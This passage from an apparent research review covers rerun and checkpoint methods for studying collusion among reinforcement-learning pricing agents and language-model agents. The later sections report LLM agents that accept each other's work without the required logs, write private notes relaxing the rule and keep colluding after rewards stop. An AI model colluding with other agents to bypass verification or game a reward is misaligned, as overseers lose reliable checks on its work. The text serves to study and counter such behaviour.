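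If the run was saved every 10,000 rounds, there are 19 more checkpoints inside the stretch. Testing all of them would take 380 restarts. Testing the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the rise, and so on, takes at most 100. But repeated halving assumes that potentiation rises once and stays up. In lineage A it rose, fell and rose again, so halving could have found the second rise and missed the first. Testing a few evenly spaced checkpoints before halving is a useful precaution. If the differences keep shrinking as the stretch gets shorter, the change was probably gradual, with no single moment to find.

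Sometimes the outcome is not likely from any checkpoint. For more than 10,000 generations after the citrate users evolved, they lived alongside bacteria that could not use citrate. The non-users then vanished between generations 43,500 and 44,000. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) tested the hypothesis that the citrate users had evolved into stronger competitors. If they had, the stronger type should already have been common in the last sample before the extinction. The researchers restarted 20 populations from that sample and 20 from generation 40,000, and ran each for 500 generations. The non-users survived in all 40 populations.

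Zero out of 20 is still consistent with a true probability of up to about 16%. But there were many thousands of non-users even at their daily low point, too many to disappear through ordinary fluctuation, so Turner and colleagues infer that a rare accident disturbed the experiment. The equivalent in a training run might be a crashed worker or a corrupted file. If a group colluded but none of its checkpoints leads to collusion again, the researcher should check the logs for such an event and check whether the saved state is complete.

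### Restarts that mix two checkpoints

Once the researcher knows that something changed between rounds 400,000 and 600,000, the next step is to find where the change is stored. It could be in one agent's weights, both agents' weights, the experience buffer, or the pool of past opponents.

Turner and colleagues solved a similar problem by mixing samples from different times. They added a non-user from generation 43,000 to single citrate-using clones from six points between generations 40,000 and 50,000, and to whole populations from after the non-users went extinct. If the citrate users had changed in a way that excluded non-users, the added non-user should have failed against the later ones. It settled at about 4 million cells per millilitre within a week against clones from every date, whether it started far below or well above that level. It could also invade the whole populations. These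 results are good evidence against such a change in the citrate users.

The 2018 review describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which the partner did matter. A virus evolved a new way into *E. coli*, and whether it did so depended on mutations in the bacteria, which were evolving at the same time. Searching only the virus's genes would have missed this.

For learning agents, the same procedure is best treated as a proposal. Han did something similar by pairing agents from separate training runs, but did not aim to find when a change happened within one run.

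The researcher would start from the later checkpoint and replace one part with its earlier version. If collusion becomes much rarer, that part was needed. The reverse exchange, which puts one later part into the earlier checkpoint, shows whether the part is enough. Continuing the invented example, with new restarts that all run for the same number of further rounds:

| State at the restart | Restarts that colluded |
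|---|---|
| Everything from round 400,000 | 2 of 20 |
| Everything from round 600,000 | 15 of 20 |
| Round 600,000, with agent A from round 400,000 | 13 of 20 |
| Round 600,000, with agent B from round 400,000 | 3 of 20 |
| Round 400,000, with agent B from round 600,000 | 12 of 20 |

Here, most of the change is in agent B. The researcher needs both directions in case two parts are each sufficient.

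The order of play can also matter. Ferguson and colleagues restarted some of their populations with the same 512 organisms in shuffled positions, and found that the arrangement strongly affected the chance of getting past the dip. The corresponding test in a league of agents is to keep the same agents and redraw the match schedule.

Trained agents are harder to mix than the messages and notes of language-model agents, because agents that trained together may not work with earlier or later versions of each other. If collusion disappears when agent B from round 400,000 is paired with agent A from round 600,000, B may lack whatever made collusion likely, or the cause may only be that these two versions never trained together.

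The researcher can avoid some mismatches by keeping an agent's optimizer state, and the statistics that rescale its observations, with its weights. The counter that controls experimentation is harder to handle. If the agent keeps its earlier counter, it will experiment more than its partner does, and this alone could break up a pattern of high prices. If it uses the later counter, it may stop experimenting before it has learned enough. The researcher can run both versions to see whether the result depends on the choice.

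If the experience buffer comes from round 400,000 and the agents from round 600,000, the agents will at first learn from the reactions of earlier versions of their partners. This may well cause a short-lived drop in collusion, so the restarts need to run for enough rounds to get past it.

A placebo exchange helps measure the effect of giving A an unfamiliar partner. The researcher restarts the run from round 590,000 with new random numbers, lets it reach round 600,000, and takes agent B from there. This B has trained for as many rounds as the original B and has nearly the same history, but it isn't the exact partner A had. If pairing it with the original A also destroys collusion, the mixed restarts are weak evidence of where the change is stored.

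It also helps to test whether the mixed agents can still do their ordinary job, for example by measuring how much each earns against a rival with a fixed price. This is particularly important when collusion seems to increase, because the exchange may have raised the profit gain only by damaging the agents' ability to compete. A forced price cut can help distinguish collusion from such damage.

### Branching a single network

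Researchers who train single networks have used branching for a related purpose. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers partway, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two finished copies. If these in-between networks made no more errors than the copies, the later randomness had not led training to a fundamentally different solution. This was true of standard image classifiers copied from an early point in training onward. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) used similar branches and placed that point within the first two or three passes through the data.

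Both studies restart from a series of saved states to find when chance stops mattering, much as an analytic replay does. But they judge this from the weights of a network trained on fixed data, whereas a group of agents generates its own changing data. There is no particular reason to expect a group to settle as early. The straight-line test also wouldn't show whether two pairs of agents behave alike, because pairs can collude equally well with very different weights, and a small difference in weights may separate a pair that punishes price cuts from one that doesn't. Restarts of a group therefore have to run until the agents either collude or fail to.

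## Reruns of agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have very rarely restarted a group of agents from partway through training, and no study in this section restored a complete group at that stage and changed one condition. Most studies trained new groups from the beginning under each condition, and a few paired fully trained agents with new partners. Most of the evidence therefore shows what tends to happen under each condition rather than how a particular group developed.

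### What Q-learning updates

Most of this work is on pricing programs that use Q-learning. After each round, the program changes one estimate in its table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation the program was in, such as the two prices from the previous round, a is the price it charged, and r is the profit it just earned. Q(s, a) is its estimate of all the profit that will follow, with later rounds counting for less. The last term is its highest estimate in the new situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ sets how much future profit counts.

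Suppose two programs in Calvano's market both charge 1.78 and earn 323 a round. With γ at 0.95, earning that forever is worth 323/0.05, or 6,460. One program then tries 1.60 and earns about 355 that round. If its best estimate for the new situation is also 6,460, the part in square brackets comes to 355 + 0.95 × 6,460 = 6,492, and undercutting looks worthwhile. If earlier price wars have lowered that estimate to 6,300, the sum is 6,340 and undercutting looks like a mistake. Asker's two programs use the same formula with γ at 0, so they compare only 355 with 323.

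The formula leaves the designer to choose whether the program learns from the latest round or from stored ones, corrects one estimate at a time or many, and keeps its estimates in a table or calculates them with a neural network. Researchers have tested each of these choices as a possible cause of high prices.

### Which experiences the agents learn from

Ordinary Q-learning uses each round once, right after it ends. With experience replay, the designer has to decide which stored rounds the program draws most often.

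Han made the chance of drawing a stored round depend on how the program had done against its rival. Each program counts, for every situation and price, how often the rival has earned more. The chance is proportional to e^(λp), where p rises with that count. If λ is positive, the program mostly relearns from the kinds of round in which its rival tends to earn more, usually because the rival charged less. If λ is negative, it mostly relearns from the kinds in which it did well compared with its rival.

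All the groups started from scratch, with ten runs for each setting. With λ at 0.02, two programs reached an average profit gain of 83%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. With λ at −0.002, most runs ended with a profit gain below zero, which means that prices were below the competitive level. Ten runs are plenty to detect a difference this large. Both settings stored 1,000 rounds and drew eight at a time, so only the rule for drawing them can explain the gap.

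Han's explanation is that when a program keeps returning to rounds in which it charged more than its rival, it learns more about high prices and is more likely to discover that both firms can do well at those prices.

Han's comparison with ordinary Q-learning is harder to interpret. The "neutral" tables, with λ at 0, stored one round and drew one round, so moving to λ = 0.02 changes how many rounds are stored and how many are used in each update, as well as the preference for certain rounds. The right control would be a table that stored 1,000 rounds and drew eight of them at random.

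The effect also depends on the number of firms. With three programs, λ = 0.02 gave an average profit gain of only 5%, and Han had to raise λ to 0.1 to reach 55%.

Han then replaced the tables with small neural networks. When the networks sampled stored rounds at random, prices moved among a few values near the competitive price of 1.47. When they favoured rounds in which they had been outperformed, prices rose, and with a large enough λ the profit gain came close to 100%. So for networks too, changing the sampling was enough to move prices from near the competitive level to near the top of the scale.

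Networks may stay competitive even without random sampling. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, covers an earlier version of Han's paper, then called *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*. In that version, replay somewhat reduced collusion among tables, but networks didn't collude with or without it. The review calls the result "unclear". Han suggests that networks may adapt too quickly for two of them to coordinate, and that random sampling makes coordination harder by breaking up the order of events. Comparing ordinary tables with randomly sampling networks changes both possible causes at once, so it can't separate their effects.

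### What the agents learn about prices they did not charge

Asker's short paper showed that two programs stop charging high prices once they can calculate what every other price would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, explore cases between this full feedback, which they call synchronous learning, and learning only from the price charged, which they call asynchronous learning. All the comparisons use fresh starts, and the main one takes the median price over 100 simulated runs.

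Full feedback requires information about the rival's price and how buyers respond to every pair of prices. A remedy that needs less information might be to let the program try other prices at random and learn what they earn. Asker and colleagues allowed these random trials for twice as long as the original programs took to settle, then switched them off and let prices settle again, but prices fell only a little.

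Asker and colleagues got far better results from a much simpler change, giving the programs the rule that people buy less when the price goes up. Suppose a firm with a unit cost of 2 sells 50 units at a price of 8. At a price of 7, it would have sold at least 50 units and earned at least 250. If the program's estimate for that price is only 200, the estimate must be too low, and the program can raise it without data on the rival's price or the exact demand.

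These two results suggest that full feedback works mainly because it corrects the low estimates for unused prices. Even a rough correction fixes much of the problem. A program with full feedback also learns more per round, because it corrects 100 estimates instead of one. That seems to matter less, since extra rounds of random experimentation hardly helped, though they also give a program more to learn from.

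The number of firms also matters here. With five firms and no weight on future profit, even programs that learned only from their own prices showed little tendency to settle on prices above the competitive level.

These results all concern programs that ignore the future. Asker and colleagues also tested programs that remembered the last round's prices and valued later profit. Full feedback still kept prices well below those of programs that learned only from their own prices, but it no longer brought them down to the competitive level.

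They also ran programs that take future profits into account but can't remember past prices. These programs can't punish a rival, yet a significant part of the gap between their prices and competitive ones remained, so punishment can't explain the whole gap.

How well programs can observe their rivals may matter less. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) reviews an experiment in which programs observed their competitors' actions only imperfectly. Collusion weakened modestly but did not disappear.

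### Tables and neural networks

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared tabular Q-learning with two more advanced methods that use neural networks, and found that the advanced methods were worse at colluding. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates future profit, as tabular Q-learning does, but calculates it with a network instead of a table. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probability of choosing each price directly, in small steps.

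One study trained pairs of pricing programs in three markets. In the first, all buyers go to the cheaper firm. The second adds a limit on how much each firm can produce. The third is Calvano's kind of market, where some buyers stay with the more expensive firm. Programs that learned with tables tended to collude more than those that used neural networks, and their prices varied more. The neural network programs generally settled closer to the competitive price, and high prices were even less likely when a DQN program was paired with a PPO program.

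Other experiments gave conflicting results. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* cites work by Hettich in which deep Q-networks reached collusive outcomes faster than tabular Q-learning did. *Algorithmic collusion* also describes networks that learned to collude faster than Calvano's programs but ended with slightly lower profits.

I think the disagreement comes partly from treating "algorithm class" as one cause. Replacing a table with a DQN changes how the program stores its estimates, and usually also which past rounds it learns from, how fast it learns and how it experiments. Han's experiments show that the choice of past rounds can by itself move networks from competitive to nearly monopoly prices. Two researchers can therefore both test "deep Q-learning" and get opposite results because of a setting that neither considered important. A better experiment would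 change these parts one at a time.

Unlike fresh starts, a controlled rerun could also test whether networks that rarely learn to collude on their own would keep colluding if they started out that way. A researcher could train two networks to reproduce the estimates in a pair of colluding tables, then let the networks go on learning. The control would be the original tables, restarted from the same point.

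Deng and colleagues had trained tabular agents compete with neural-network agents, which soon earned more than the tabular agents. The review reports a similar experiment in which a DQN exploited a slower tabular agent instead of colluding with it. But the trained tabular agent had lost its training partner as well as facing a different kind of opponent. To separate the effects of these two changes, we need to know how it would do against a tabular agent it hadn't trained with.

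### Trained agents with new rivals

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, tests this directly. They trained pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano's market with 20 possible prices and eight levels of unit cost, from 1 to 1.7. They ran 250 training sessions at each cost level. The product's quality rose with its cost, so the profits available under competition and under monopoly did not change from one cost level to the next.

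Training took more than two million rounds on average. By the end, the collusion index (the two firms' average profit gain) was between 70% and 87%, depending on the cost level. The programs also punished forced price cuts.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then restored the trained strategies and matched each program with a rival from another session. They turned off learning and random experimentation, drew new starting prices at random, and measured profits over the next 1,000 rounds. When both firms had the same cost as in training, the index fell to about zero on average. Letting the programs play on until prices settled again made no difference.

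When the new rival also had a different cost, the index fell by 72% on average, from about 80% to about 22%. The remainder came mostly from the lower-cost firm's profit, so it is weak evidence that the newly paired agents were colluding.

Each program has a fixed response to each of the 400 possible pairs of previous prices, so one can start from any pair of prices and follow two programs' responses until prices stop changing or begin to repeat. The researchers show two pairs of programs that had settled at the same high price in training. One pair returned to that price from every starting point, the other from only some. The programs had learned different ways of getting back to the same price, so when the researchers matched a program from one pair with a program from the other, there were several possible outcomes, none of them the shared high price.

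The programs got random starting prices along with their new rivals, but the main experiment has no arm in which the *original* partners start from random prices. Part of the fall may therefore come from the starting prices, since, as we just saw, some of the original partners would not have returned to their earlier prices either. The missing control would take very little compute, because the strategies are frozen and there are only 400 starting points to check.

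The programs regained the ability to collude with programs they hadn't trained with when Eschenbaum and colleagues let them keep learning without random experimentation. Even among firms with different costs, average profit gains returned to between 65% and 88%. But this took so many rounds that the researchers doubt it could happen in a real market. A firm that trains its program in a simulation and then stops its learning would probably not end up colluding, though it might if it could let the program keep learning.

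The researchers also tried to make high prices survive a change of rival. They gave each program only its own last price as input, which reduced the number of possible situations from 400 to 20. At the higher cost levels, the programs still earned high profits in training, and they now earned almost as much against a rival they hadn't trained with. Because they had fewer situations to respond to, their behavior was less fitted to a particular partner.

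The paper calls this robust collusion, but it isn't collusion by the narrower definition, because such a program never receives its rival's price and so can't respond to a price cut.

Programs that still see both prices can also learn to collude with partners they didn't train with. Han's tolerant programs, the ones with a positive λ, kept prices near the monopoly level when Han paired them across separate training runs. The way programs learn therefore affects how closely their collusion depends on one partner, and results from one kind of Q-learning may not hold for others.

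### Help that the other agent cannot see

Cooperation can fail even when agents have nothing to gain from being selfish. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, studies this with a small game called the Manitokan task. The game is named after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods for others to find.

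Two agents move around a grid, each seeing only the nine squares around it. Each has a locked door, but there is just one key. An agent that opens its door earns a reward of 0.5. If both doors are open within 150 steps, each agent earns another 1. Humans can easily see that the best plan is to use the key and then put it down so that the other agent can use it.

An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so this isn't strictly a social dilemma. But it is hard for agents to learn that dropping the key helps. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there. The agent that dropped it gets its reward much later, and only if the other has already learned to pick up the key and open a door. This rarely happens early in training, so dropping the key usually seems to achieve nothing.

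Malenfant and Richards trained new agents with nine learning methods, several designed to teach agents to cooperate. They used ten seeds, each with 32 copies of the game running in parallel for 10,000 episodes. The parallel games train the same agents, so each method had ten independent runs. With every method, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some learned to open their own doors and keep the key, while others stopped opening doors almost entirely.

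The researchers then changed what the agents could observe. They first added the most obvious missing information, telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key. They tried this with four of the methods, and all four still did worse than chance.

Next, they added the agent's own last action. This made a large difference to one method, a fairly plain form of policy gradient, which makes an action more likely when the rewards that follow it are better than expected. Agents trained this way now opened both doors much more often than chance. They had a memory, and once it included their own actions, they could connect the later reward to having dropped the key.

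The other methods still failed when given a record of the agent's own actions, and policy gradient had failed without one. Among the combinations tested, success therefore required both policy gradient and the record, and adding only one of them would have suggested that it didn't matter.

Even the successful agents varied a lot from run to run. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the shared reward, because its value to one agent depends on the other's behavior, which changes with every update. They derived a correction to the learning rule that accounts for this without access to the other agent's policy. The correction made success more consistent, which supports their explanation, although it could have steadied training for other reasons.

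All the runs started from scratch, so we don't know whether agents need the record of their actions only to discover that dropping the key leads to reward, or also to keep dropping it. We could test this by restarting from agents that already cooperate and hiding their last action. But their networks were trained with that input, so the agents might do badly simply because an input is missing. A placebo arm that hides an irrelevant input would give some idea of how large this effect is.

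### Training language models not to collude

Weight training produces the collusion among pricing programs, but language-model agents can start colluding while their weights stay fixed. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weight training can prevent this, using a game much like Cahyono's. Over ten episodes, two agents each solve a task and review the other's work. As in Cahyono's game, the complete logs they need for approval are too long to send.

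The game rewards correct verdicts. If the partner's work is right with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The partner was right about 87% of the time, so accepting earned about 8.7 on average and rejecting about 1.3. The agents learn this from the feedback, write private notes about it, and begin to break the rule.

One might try to fix the reward by adding a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ (unrelated to Han's λ) for accepting work that is wrong. Accepting unseen work still pays whenever

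λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The better the agents are at their tasks, the larger the penalty needed to discourage them from approving work unseen. It has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, and 36 if the agents improve to 95%.

PROVE instead bases the reward for a verdict on the evidence behind it. An agent that accepts without the log always loses 1, and one that rejects without it loses nothing. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. This reward changes only the agents' weights. In their context, they still see the game's original feedback, which marks their rejections as wrong.

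Luo, Fu and colleagues started from the released model Qwen3.6-27B and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Training took 12 updates and 192 games of six episodes each. They ran every sequence of tasks four times and reinforced the decisions that scored better than the corresponding decisions in the other three games. They also rewarded each agent for solving its own task, so that it wouldn't get worse at its tasks as it learned to review more strictly.

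On ten new task sequences, the untrained model colluded in 65% of episodes and the trained one in 1%. The 95% interval for the difference was 58 to 69 percentage points. The trained agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87% before training.

This comparison leaves little doubt that the trained model behaves differently, but it tests the whole training package at once. To find out what one part of it does, the researchers trained another adapter from the same starting model without the reward for task-solving. They compared the two after four updates, in games of six episodes:

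| Model | Episodes with collusion | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Trained without the task reward | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained with the full method | 8.3% | 86.7% |

The two trained models differ in one setting, so comparing them is close to a proper test of the task reward. But the intervals come from resampling the ten task sequences and don't include the variation between training runs. Another run with the same settings might have ended at 15% instead of 8.3%, or at 18% instead of 25%. Ruling this out would require several training runs in each arm.

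The evidence-based reward, which is the main idea, has no such test. No arm trained the model on the game's own reward, with or without a penalty. The formula gives a good reason to expect those versions to fail, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the exact reward used.

A better-isolated result comes from pairing trained and untrained agents, as in the mixed restarts of the previous section:

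| Reviewer | Partner | Verdicts that accept without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5% |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5% |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0% |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5% |

The result depends almost entirely on the reviewer's own weights. Changing its partner changes the result by three or four points, which could be due to chance. With the pricing programs, by contrast, changing the partner was enough to end the collusion. One likely reason is that a pricing program's best response depends on what its rival does, whereas PROVE's reward for rejecting unseen work is the same whoever did the work.

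The agents' notes give some idea of what changed. After feedback that a rejection was wrong, untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for trained agents. After writing such a note, untrained agents accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for trained agents. When they had not written such a note, the rates were 9% for untrained agents and 2% for trained agents.

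Training seems to have worked mainly by weakening the link between the note and the next verdict, rather than by making relaxing notes rarer. Overall, untrained agents gave in after 58% of the rejections they were told were wrong. We estimate that this figure would fall to about 29% if they wrote as few relaxing notes as the trained agents but acted on them as before, and to about 7% if they wrote as many notes as before but acted like the trained agents afterwards. These estimates are rough, because the researchers identified relaxing notes by keywords and the two models' notes may differ in other ways.

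Luo, Fu and colleagues also tested the model at several points during training. In games of ten episodes, collusion fell from 65% to 47% over the first four updates, then to 11% by the sixth. They did not restart training from any of these checkpoints. Restarting several times from the fourth update, with and without the task reward, would show whether that reward contributed to the sudden drop. Each restart would need only two more updates, or 32 games.

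## Reruns of language-model agents that already collude

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono ran controlled reruns of complete groups of agents, which none of the reinforcement-learning studies did. The language models' weights stayed fixed, so each saved state is a transcript, and the results are about the agents' memory rather than their training.

### The game and the saved pairs

Shi, Zhang and Yang built the game to study how collusion begins, and agents colluded in 94% of their runs across ten models. Cahyono used the game to study what happens after collusion begins. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play repeated episodes. In each episode, both get a short Python function with its specification, test it, and record whether it has a bug. Software logs every tool call. Each agent then sends the other agent two messages of at most 200 characters and accepts or rejects the other's work.

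The complete logs that the rule requires run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, so only a rejection follows the rule. But an agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether its partner's work is right, and another 10 if the partner correctly judges the agent's work. Rejecting work that is right therefore earns nothing. After the episode, each agent is told which verdicts were wrong and writes a private reflection. All of this stays in its context.

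An episode is collusive when both agents accept. Cahyono counted collusion as formed at the second collusive episode, since a single one might be an isolated judgement, and saved the transcript at that point. He did this for 15 pairs of agents on each of three models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Collusion took about six rewarded episodes to form with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek and seven with Gemini.

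Every main arm resumed the same 15 transcripts per model with one change, usually for five more episodes. Each pair kept its own task order across arms, so the arms differed only in that change and in chance variation in the models' replies.

### Stopping the reward

The figures show how often both agents accepted after the branch point:

| Change at the branch point | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
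|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward without notice removed the points, the review and the request for a reflection together, and collusion hardly changed. The drop from 83% to 78% in GPT-6-Luna is no evidence of an effect, because a second set of unchanged reruns from the same transcripts, which Cahyono ran as a control for another comparison, also came out at 78%.

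The next arm also told the agents about the change, opening each episode with a notice that rewards were no longer paid and that the verification rules still applied. Collusion in GPT-6-Luna fell to 56%, though it was lower in only 8 of the 15 histories (p = 0.11 on the sign test), and collusion barely changed in the other two models. The agents' standing instructions still asked them to maximize their reward, but this probably doesn't explain why they kept colluding, because collusion in GPT-6-Luna was still 59% when Cahyono deleted that section of the instructions.

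The pairs that never had a reward didn't collude once in 450 episodes, so the combination of reward points and review was needed to start the collusion but not to sustain it. The review tells an agent that its rejection was wrong. Because those pairs received neither the points nor the review, the experiment can't show whether the agents learned to accept from the points or from the corrections.

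### Making collusion costly

Once the reward stops, an agent loses nothing by accepting, and the rule is its only reason to reject. In two other arms, Cahyono therefore kept the reward and deducted 10 points each time an agent accepted without the complete log. When the penalty was not explained, it had no significant effect on any model.

This is weak evidence about penalties in general, because a 10-point penalty only cancels out what a correct acceptance earns, and a larger one might have worked. If the partner is right nine times out of ten, accepting loses 1 point on average and rejecting earns 1. An agent that noticed its lower reward and tried rejecting would usually be no better off in that episode, and these arms lasted only four episodes.

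The audit arm charged the same penalty and added a message saying that the acceptance broke the rule. Collusion in GPT-6-Luna fell in all 15 histories. Only the message differed between the two arms, so it must account for the further drop. The message had much less effect on DeepSeek, and in Gemini collusion fell in only 3 histories, which could be chance.

### Replacing one agent

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and let it continue under the same name, without telling either agent. After the reward stopped, the remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini, while the agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

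An episode counts as collusive only if both agents accept, so by that measure replacement ended collusion in every run. However, one agent still broke the rule most of the time, which the pair's rate alone would not show. Recording each agent's behaviour separately is useful whenever an arm changes only one of them.

The newcomer had some influence, since the GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders had accepted 88% and 100% of the time alongside their former partners. Telling GPT-6-Luna's colluders about the replacement made no further difference, but none of the reasons they gave for their verdicts mentioned it, so the notice may not have affected their reasoning.

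With the reward still running, collusion came back. Cahyono counted how often a pair reached two new mutual acceptances within five episodes:

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colluder and one newcomer | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Both agents wiped | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The second row is the right control because it shows how quickly collusion would form again if neither agent had a colluder's memory. For DeepSeek, the comparison can't show a difference, since fresh pairs always colluded within four episodes.

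The faster return of collusion could mean that the colluder teaches the newcomer to accept, or that the newcomer learns from the reward at the usual speed and collusion returns sooner only because the other agent already accepts. The newcomers' own verdicts help separate these explanations. In Gemini, newcomers accepted 49% of the time beside a colluder, compared with 22% for agents in pairs where both were fresh. In GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 40% and 31%, and the difference was not consistent across histories. There is good evidence only in Gemini that the colluder influenced the newcomer.

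Collusion also returned when the newcomer was a different model. Across the six combinations, it returned in 69 of 90 runs, whereas two fresh agents colluded in 38 of 90. The rate was higher than with fresh agents in every combination, but the sign test showed collusion clearly returning faster than it first arose in only two. The result depended heavily on how readily the newcomer's model accepted collusion when fresh. DeepSeek newcomers soon joined in, whereas collusion between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini was slow to return.

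Cahyono contrasts these colluders with Q-learning programs, which usually stop colluding when they face an unfamiliar rival. A colluding language model has learned to treat a summary as good enough, and it can do this with any partner's work.

### Wiping and editing memory

Wiping both memories ended collusion in all three models. The control for this arm is the silent reward stop, which differs only in that the agents still remember their history.

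Wiping both agents removed what sustained the collusion, but the reward, which Cahyono left on, started it again. The agents colluded in 12% of the next five episodes in GPT-6-Luna, 79% in DeepSeek and 16% in Gemini.

To find which part of the memory mattered, Cahyono deleted one part from both agents as the reward silently stopped:

| Deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
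| Chat between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with each verdict | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same behaviour evidently depends on different records in different models. For GPT-6-Luna, the chat was necessary and the stated reasons mattered a lot. When Cahyono deleted both the reasons and the reflections, its rate fell to 3%. In DeepSeek, the records could apparently substitute for one another, but Cahyono didn't delete them in pairs for that model to find out how many are needed.

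In Gemini, the effect of removing the chat varied with how collusion had begun. Collusion stayed at 96% in the five pairs that had explicitly agreed in the chat to accept each other's work, but fell to 22% in the ten pairs where an agent had relaxed the rule on its own. Cahyono suggests that the pairs with an agreement had repeated it elsewhere, for instance in their reasons. The pairs weren't assigned to these groups, so the groups may also differ in other ways.

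Deleting text also shortens the context, and no arm removed the same amount of irrelevant text to control for this. Deleting the reflections serves as a partial placebo, since it had little effect. But deleting the chat leaves GPT-6-Luna with a record of verdicts on evidence it can no longer see, and that mismatch might itself make the agent stricter.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more careful set of controls for a single message. Its reruns delete the partner's message, replace it with dummy text in the same format, present the agent's own words as the partner's, or present the partner's words as the agent's own. A researcher can then separate the effect of receiving any message from the effects of its content and apparent sender. Making the same edits to Cahyono's chat logs would show which of these effects GPT-6-Luna's collusion depends on.

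In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only their most recent episodes after a silent reward stop:

| Memory kept | Collusion in episodes 1–5 | Collusion in episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 18 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Last five episodes | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Last two episodes | 0 of 25 | Not run |

He concludes that the memory of the rewarded period sustains collusion, and that unrewarded episodes of collusion can't sustain it on their own. The fading fits the first claim, but the pilot doesn't really test the second. By episode 6, the agents with a five-episode memory remembered only unrewarded play, but they had colluded in just 6 of those 25 episodes, so they mostly remembered rejections. A better test would be to take the full-history runs after ten unrewarded episodes, delete only the rewarded episodes from the agents' memory, and restart,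 so that the agents still remember plenty of unrewarded collusion.

### Repairing the channel

Cahyono also removed the conflict between the rule and the channel by telling the agents that they could send complete logs. Accepting good work then broke no rule, so counting mutual acceptances was no longer useful. Instead, he made Bob's work faulty for three episodes and counted how often Alice accepted it.

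Colluding agents accepted faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it, so a history of collusion made almost no difference once the evidence was available.

However, the control in this comparison wiped the agents' memory, and no arm combined the same faulty work with the old, narrow channel. The result shows how colluders behave after the repair, but not how many faulty pieces of work the repair stopped them from accepting. It also doesn't show whether they would insist on a complete log if a partner who could send one sent a summary instead.

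The repair is still the most practical of these remedies because an operator doesn't have to detect each violation or erase what the agents know about their work. But Cahyono built his experiment around a known conflict between a rule and a reward, and he acknowledges that the cause may be hard to identify in other settings.

### Are they only repeating themselves?

Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a transcript that ends in acceptances might produce more acceptances regardless of what the agents had learned. To test this, Cahyono cut each history just before its first mutual acceptance, when most of the verdicts in it were rejections. He then changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Agents that were only continuing the pattern would have kept rejecting, but 88 of the first 90 verdicts were acceptances.

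The control shows that the agents don't blindly repeat rejections. It is weaker evidence that they don't blindly repeat acceptances, because the new rule in the control gave them a reason to switch, while the colluders whose reward had stopped had no new reason to change. The test is also weak for DeepSeek, because its shortened histories contained only about two rejections on average.

The repaired channel is a better check because those agents had a record of accepting and still rejected 133 of 135 faulty pieces of work. In another pilot, Cahyono closed the channel completely, and GPT-6-Luna's colluders accepted only 4 times in 60. They seem to have learned a rule of thumb for what counts as enough evidence, and they rarely accept when there is none.

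That pilot also tested whether collusion spreads to other kinds of misconduct. It used ten GPT-6-Luna histories in three versions: colluding, cut off before collusion, and wiped. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner would lose 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". The colluders had just accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without a log, but none lied to the auditor. They also accepted only 2 of 27 wrong answers when the partner admitted that the answer might be wrong and asked for a favour.

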